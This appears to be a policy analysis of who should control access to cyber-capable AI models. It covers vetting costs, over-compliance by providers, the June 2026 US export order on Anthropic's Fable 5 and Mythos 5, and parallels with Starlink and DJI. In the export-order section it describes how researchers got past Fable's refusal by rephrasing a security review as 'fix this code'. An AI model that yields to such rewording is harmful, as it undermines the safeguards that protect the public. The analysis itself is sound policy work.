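Commey's formula leaves out leaks from recipients, but they can be added to the attackers' rate, λ. Suppose each of 200 members has a leak rate of 0.005 a year, or roughly a one in 200 chance of letting an attacker in. Together they add 1.0 to λ, and the defenders' chance of finishing first within a year falls from 70 to about 56 per cent. With 2,000 members and the same leak rate for each, it would be about 19 per cent. A programme that admits more defenders must therefore make each one less likely to leak, or the defenders will lose much of their head start.

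These figures are based on the assumption that a leak gives the attacker lasting use of the model. Stolen weights would do so, but Anthropic's members use a hosted model, and the company can close a stolen account. Anthropic also stores data on members' use of the model to look for misuse, although it exempts some organisations. From 15 December 2026, even the Defense tier will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer accept long-lived access keys. The model's findings can still leak from members. An intruder who copies a bank's list of unrepaired flaws keeps it after Anthropic closes the account.

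### The cost of checking everyone

To get Red Team access, an organisation must confirm that it uses background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outgoing network traffic. A testing firm also needs a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a published flaw. Without either, a small firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. These are sensible ways to keep criminals out, but they favour firms that already have the paperwork, and a skilled tester who has just started a business might have to wait a year.

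A small security firm that protects ten hospitals needs one approval to use the model itself and another to use it in serving the hospitals. It may then give the hospitals finished results that its staff have reviewed, but may not let the hospitals query the model. This arrangement could cover many poorly funded defenders with little effort, because Anthropic would have to vet one firm instead of ten hospitals.

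Checking everyone directly would take a large staff. If each application took a reviewer one hour, 200,000 applications would keep about 110 people busy for a year, and the higher tiers surely take longer. Anthropic says high demand is already delaying Red Team decisions. Quicker checks would admit more defenders but also more impostors, so the October terms give the fewest abilities to people who pass the lightest check.

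### Attacks on those left out

Protecting the largest organisations may lead attackers to target others. A hypothetical criminal group attempts 100 attacks a month, 60 against members of an access programme and 40 against everyone else. At first, it succeeds in 5 per cent of its attacks on members and 10 per cent of its attacks on non-members. The programme then cuts the group's success rate against members to 1 per cent.

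| Situation | Attempts on members | Attempts on others | Break-ins a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 60 | 40 | 7 |
| Attackers keep their targets | 60 | 40 | 4.6 |
| Attackers all switch to others | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| All switch, but shared repairs cut others' risk to 6% | 0 | 100 | 6 |

With these numbers, the programme increases total break-ins if more than about 27 of the 60 attempts move. It could still reduce total harm, since a break-in at a cloud company can expose thousands of its customers. There is little evidence of how many attacks have moved. Mosk's comparison of Glasswing members with Chinese technology firms covered only large companies, so it can't show what happened to hospitals or small businesses.

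The best reply to this objection, shown in the last row of the table, is that members repair software that other people use. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker create a convincing fake website for a bank. The maintainers fixed it, and the fix protects anyone who installs it, including people unknown to Anthropic. An early repair to Windows or a popular browser can reach many more small organisations than any access programme could vet, especially if updates install automatically.

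The reply is weaker for organisations that install updates late. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so a clinic that waits six months to install it may be in more danger than before. The reply also doesn't apply to software that only one organisation uses, or to badly configured networks, because someone has to examine each of those systems individually. On 8 October Anthropic began sending engineers to work on site with the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and offered open-source projects free regular scans. Volunteers still have to decide which of the reports from those scans are real.

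## Restrictions carried out by private companies

Anthropic decides who counts as a defender in its access programmes and can close an account within minutes. Governments often rely on companies to carry out restrictions because the companies can act quickly, already run the service and keep records of who uses it. But companies also have customers, investors and political interests of their own. In the Spanish Civil War, an oil company and some banks changed what each side could buy without a government order.

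### The cost of serving the wrong customer

Under American export law, the government can fine a company more than $370,000 for each violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. It can do so even if the company did not know it was breaking the rules. A company that wrongly turns away a legitimate customer usually loses only the profit on that account.

Suppose a provider earns $1,000 a year from each customer and expects to lose $1 million in fines and legal costs for each barred user it serves. Five of its 1,000 applicants are barred, but it can't tell which. Serving them all would earn the provider about $1 million and cost it $5 million, so it refuses them all. Suppose also that each legitimate customer would use the model to prevent $20,000 of damage, and that each barred user would cause $2 million of damage. Serving everyone would prevent $19.9 million of damage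 and cause $10 million. The refusal therefore saves the provider about $4 million and leaves the public $9.9 million worse off.

In general, if m is the profit on a legitimate customer and F the expected cost of serving a barred one, the provider will serve a group of customers it can't tell apart only if the share of barred users is below

m/(m + F).

With F at $1 million, the provider will take very different risks for different customers.

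| Yearly profit on the account | Highest share of barred users the provider will accept |
|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 11 |

A provider therefore has much more reason to shut out volunteers than to shut out banks, even if both are equally trustworthy. Better identification can partly solve this. If a $200 check stops 90 per cent of barred users, checking all 1,000 applicants costs $200,000 and reduces the expected penalties to $500,000, so the provider can serve the rest and make nearly $300,000. It would still refuse a volunteer whose account would earn it $50, because the check costs more than that.

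Banks have behaved much like this provider. In 2014 BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A charity's account earns a bank very little by comparison. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American association of nonprofits, published a survey of organisations that work abroad. Two thirds had trouble with their banks, most often delayed transfers, and 42 per cent resorted to carrying cash, which is harder for the authorities to trace than a bank transfer. The association campaigns for easier access to banking, but the result is plausible.

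Exemptions often fail to prevent this over-compliance. American sanctions on Iran exempt medicine, but Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that banks and suppliers were refusing lawful medical sales. Patients with a rare skin disease, for example, could not get the Swedish dressings they needed.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki measured a related effect in 2016, using records of international bank payments. After an international body listed a country as having weak controls on money laundering, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent. Some of the missing payments may have been criminal, so over-compliance may not explain the whole fall.

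### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

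The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and also competes with it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. Sacks said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that the company had refused. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

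Anthropic disputes this account. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the company says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never genuinely sought its cooperation. In its public statement that night, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop.

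Anthropic sent Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advises the Commerce Department on export rules, and she describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked the models to review code for security problems, using some code with known flaws and some in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the results by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that nobody can block such requests without making the model worse at repairing software.

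Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the one attack demonstration that Fable had produced. If this is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could already get everything in the report from other models. Anthropic chose these tests and had an interest in the result, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved also came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading.

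The government still had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Someone who finds one small gap may soon find a larger one, and officials could not know within three days of the launch how far this bypass would go. A pause of a few weeks is worthwhile if it prevents a disaster. But this argument supports a pause for all users while experts examine the evidence, and the order applied to people based on their nationality. Christakis points out that it covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

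There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, whose own models will be judged by it.

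On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed approved American organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

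### Was using Fable an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds. One, a provision of the 2018 export control law, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department had used similar letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

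The military intelligence rule is a poor fit for such a broad restriction because it names particular countries, and a Canadian nurse using Fable, for example, has no connection to Russian intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that worry.

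Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a deeper problem with calling the use of a hosted model an export. The deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that access amounts to release because users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. In a similar case, however, the regulations do not count it as an export to show a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it.

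Rozenshtein suggests another route, treating the model's answers themselves as controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. This would cover some answers, but it hardly justifies banning all of them, including help with a school essay, unless the safeguards are too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

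An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the order a week later, so the question may remain open until someone challenges another order.

### What defenders lost

The loss lasted almost three weeks. Within two days, more than 40 security specialists had signed an open letter saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). By the end of the week, over 100 had signed.

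American defenders were among those affected. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's teams that test government networks by attacking them had reportedly been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, and may have been able to keep using an earlier version.

Allied defenders waited longer for Mythos because the list of 26 June contained only American organisations. The effect on European institutions is hard to judge, since some did not yet have the model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the European Union agreed on access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in early June, but Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* reports that ENISA was still negotiating on 18 June. ThreatCluster's *UK Banks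 Denied Access to Mythos AI Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) reports that British banks also had no access at the end of May, two weeks before the order, and that OpenAI had offered nine of them GPT-5.5-Cyber instead.

Nobody seems to have linked a particular break-in to the suspension. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the work in Amazon's report, and defenders could use those models too, which limits the harm to them. The losses were probably greatest for organisations partway through searching their own systems with Mythos 5, and for businesses that had built Fable into automated processes, which stopped without warning. As for attackers, Moussouris wrote in July that the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese developers who distil American models but had not slowed them down.

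Anthropic blocked more people than the order named. A bank loses little income when it drops a charity, but Anthropic had just withdrawn its best product from its paying customers, and it sent senior technical staff to Washington to get the order lifted. Over-compliance is likely to last longest when the people shut out are too few or too poor to affect the company's income much.

That danger is greater among the company's customers. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might have to find out which employees and contractors were foreign nationals and whether any internal tool sent those people's requests to a controlled model. A hospital with staff from 30 countries might well find it easier to stop using the model.

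### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While the order was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

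OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, with plans for a general release within weeks. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, partly because it keeps the best tools from defenders. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models overnight. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary the government's new system of reviewing models before release is, since Anthropic took part in such a review and still received an export order.

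The preview gave approved defenders a short head start, much as Glasswing did, and no existing user lost anything. This made it gentler than the order to Anthropic. But the public could not tell why some companies were on the list and others were not, and a small security firm is less likely than a large one to have contacts at OpenAI or the White House.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX has changed the course of a war more directly than any AI company, and in both directions. It switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded and within hours of a Ukrainian minister's public request. Ukrainian troops soon depended on it to direct drones and artillery and had no comparable substitute.

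That September, Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to guide explosive boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. SpaceX had not enabled the service there, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, refused an emergency request to do so. He said agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this.

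A second decision from the same month may have done more damage. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including part of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least 100 terminals reportedly lost service, and troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. If Reuters is right, one man cut off a defender's communications during a battle, apparently because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. American officials shared that fear at the time, but no government had asked him to act on it.

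SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops bought terminals through intermediaries, and by January 2026 they were mounting them on attack drones. SpaceX first restricted terminals that were moving at the speed of a drone. In early February, Ukraine's defence ministry drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the others in the country. This also cut off some Ukrainian soldiers, who had been using terminals bought by volunteers, until they registered.

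Russia had no satellite network of similar quality to use instead. In the middle of that month, Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to AFP's analysis of maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute thought the Starlink block had probably helped. Russia was also restricting Telegram, a messaging app that its own troops used, and this may also have contributed to their difficulties.

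### DJI and Chinese drone parts

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's small camera drones, had much less control over its products once it had sold them. In March 2022 Ukraine asked it to stop Russian forces from using its drones. DJI replied that it could not disable individual drones. It said it could create a no-fly zone over the whole country if Ukraine formally requested one, but this would have grounded Ukrainian drones as well.

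On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine, saying that it did not want anyone to use its drones in combat. Both armies kept buying them. Ukrainian volunteers bought them in European shops, and Russian buyers used dealers in China, Central Asia and the Gulf. A year later the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, so the suspension had not ended the supply. It probably raised prices and caused delays for both sides, but there is too little evidence to say which side it hurt more.

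The Chinese government's own restrictions may be applied less evenly in practice. From September 2023 it required licences to export certain drone engines, cameras and radio equipment, and banned exports of civilian drones for military use. The rules applied to every destination. In May 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine and other European countries while still supplying Russia. China denies favouring either side. Zelensky had an interest in making the accusation, but Reuters found in 2025 that Chinese engines were reaching a Russian maker of attack drones in shipments labelled as refrigeration units.

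Ukraine also kept importing large quantities of Chinese parts and began to make more of its own. If Zelensky is right, Russia's advantage comes from a long land border with China and from officials who are less inclined to stop shipments across it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to change the terms. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that no American company had received this label before. The label was still in force in mid-June, while Anthropic fought it in court, according to Forecast International's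 *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

Anthropic's terms restricted two uses and left the military free to use the models for everything else, including defending its networks. The government's response restricted much more, ending most official use of the models and putting pressure on military contractors to drop them too. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon, so the dispute probably had little lasting effect on American military strength. Some military use of Anthropic's models also continued, as the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos that spring.

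A company that believes its model is too unreliable to choose human targets has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and a general who plans around a tool needs to know that its maker won't withdraw it during a war, as Musk reportedly did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that governments, not companies, will decide which models and uses are too dangerous. This describes the outcome in Washington fairly well, but not Ukraine in 2022, where the government that needed the service had no authority over the company.

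The Pentagon dispute also made the order of 12 June look suspicious. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but when a government gives no public reasons for a restriction, defenders who lose access can't tell whether the cause was a danger posed by the model or a dispute with the company.

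| Case | Who decided | Who lost access | Who had a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government; Anthropic extended it to everyone | All users | Most users, for routine work; few for the hardest tasks |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | White House asked; OpenAI agreed | Nobody, but most users had to wait | Users of older models |
| Starlink, September 2022 | SpaceX | Ukrainian forces in some areas | Nobody |
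| Starlink, February 2026 | Ukraine and SpaceX | Russian forces; briefly some Ukrainians | Russia, but much worse |
| DJI, April 2022 | DJI | Buyers in Russia and Ukraine | Both, through dealers abroad |
| Drone parts, since 2023 | Chinese government | Military buyers everywhere, in principle | Both; Russia probably more easily |
| Pentagon contract, February 2026 | Anthropic on two uses; US government on the rest | US agencies and some contractors | The Pentagon, through OpenAI and others |

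### States that depend on foreign models

Politicians in several allied countries concluded from the June order that they could no longer count on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared dependence on a few models to the weaknesses that the 2008 financial crisis exposed, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). French politicians from the far right to the far left called for more technological independence.

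Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, make the most careful version of this argument. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The most capable AI models are becoming important for defending a country's computer systems.
2. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of these models, and the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them.
3. Either government can cut off foreign users within days, including allies.
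4. Attackers will keep similar abilities, because they can download open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts.
5. A country that depends on foreign models may therefore lose them for defence while still facing them in attacks.

The third premise was speculative before June 2026 and is now well supported, at least for the United States. The first is less certain. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords, and that a poor country would almost certainly gain more security by fixing those than by spending the same money on training models.

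They also reject the remedy of a country building its own leading model. This would need a cluster of about 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts. The country would then have to spend more every year to keep up. Even among the national AI projects in one index, about 70 per cent have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

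As a cheaper form of protection, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store the weights of a good open-weight model and keep enough computing power in the country to run it for hospitals, power companies and ministries. This would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting the model to the national language would cost a few million more. They also recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and regularly practise switching to the local model. They advise governments to negotiate guarantees of access, including advance consultation and exemptions for allies, and small countries to share the cost of computing power.

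Suppose the best hosted model finds 90 per cent of the flaws in a country's tax system and the stored model finds 60 per cent. If the hosted model is unavailable for three weeks, a ministry with the stored model can continue at two thirds of its usual rate instead of stopping. The stored model is much less useful if the ministry has never tried it, because connecting a new model to old systems might take longer than the three weeks.

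Woodward and Rogoyski answer most of the objections to this analysis. One objection is that such controls always fail in the end, as the American restrictions on encryption did. They reply that the controls fail slowly, and that being locked out for months would do real harm while models are improving quickly. Another is that the June 2026 order was an aberration, since the government reversed it within three weeks. But the government kept the power to repeat the order, and Woodward and Rogoyski see a pattern in its other steps, such as an executive order on 2 June that had set up a review of new models before release. They admit that they are generalising from one case.

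Christakis objects to the claim that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. He argues that officials wanted to shut off the models for everyone and used export law, which works by nationality, because they had no other quick way to do it. He notes that the government reportedly first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have covered Americans too. This account of the motive is convincing, but it offers allies little reassurance, since they still lost access to the models and the first organisations to get Mythos back were all American.

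Relying on open-weight models as a fallback is also risky because the best ones are Chinese. China could stop publishing them, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on their use. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to keep their own copies of the weights, although a stored model gradually becomes outdated.

Dependent countries also have some power over their suppliers. American chip companies rely on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and American AI companies earn a growing share of their income abroad. Europe built the Galileo navigation satellites after years of relying on America's GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000. If allies come to see American AI as Europe saw GPS, American companies will lose customers. That risk gives Washington a reason to offer the guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski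 propose.

### When private enforcement helps defenders

SpaceX and Anthropic each cut off users at short notice in 2026. SpaceX's cutoff helped defenders, while Anthropic's probably hurt them. The technical difference was in how well users could be identified. Every Starlink terminal has its own identity, and Ukraine's authorities could find out which ones belonged to their soldiers. Anthropic had accounts but didn't know its users' nationality, and knowing it would have done little to help identify attackers.

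Good identification lets a company block a narrower group. SpaceX could disconnect a single terminal without affecting others, whereas DJI could only offer to ground every drone in Ukraine. Good identification also makes mistakes easier to correct. A Ukrainian unit that lost its connection in February 2026 could register to get it back, but a unit that lost coverage in Kherson in 2022 was in the middle of a battle and had no registration process to use. A restriction can ruin a defence even if the company reverses it within a day, because the attack may come before then.

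A company can use these abilities equally well against defenders, either deliberately or because it misjudges them. SpaceX cut off Russian drones through its control over coverage, which it had earlier used to cut off Ukrainian troops. Private enforcement is therefore safest for defenders when someone accountable to them helps decide whom to block, as Ukraine's defence ministry did when it drew up the list.

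Governments can also change the costs that lead companies to block too many people. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that AI developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A developer that met their standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The proposal does not cover export penalties, but the same idea could apply to them. If the provider in the first example faced the $1 million loss only when it had skipped a proper check, it could afford to serve nearly everyone who passed one. However, companies might then do only the minimum that the standard requires and stop looking for attackers who know how to pass the checks.

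Another option is to make companies compensate legitimate customers they refuse. In that example, the provider would rather serve all 1,000 applicants without checks than pay more than about $4,000 to each legitimate customer it refused. A smaller payment would be enough to make it offer the $200 check to applicants who volunteer for it. For now, a defender refused by mistake can usually only ask the company to reconsider.
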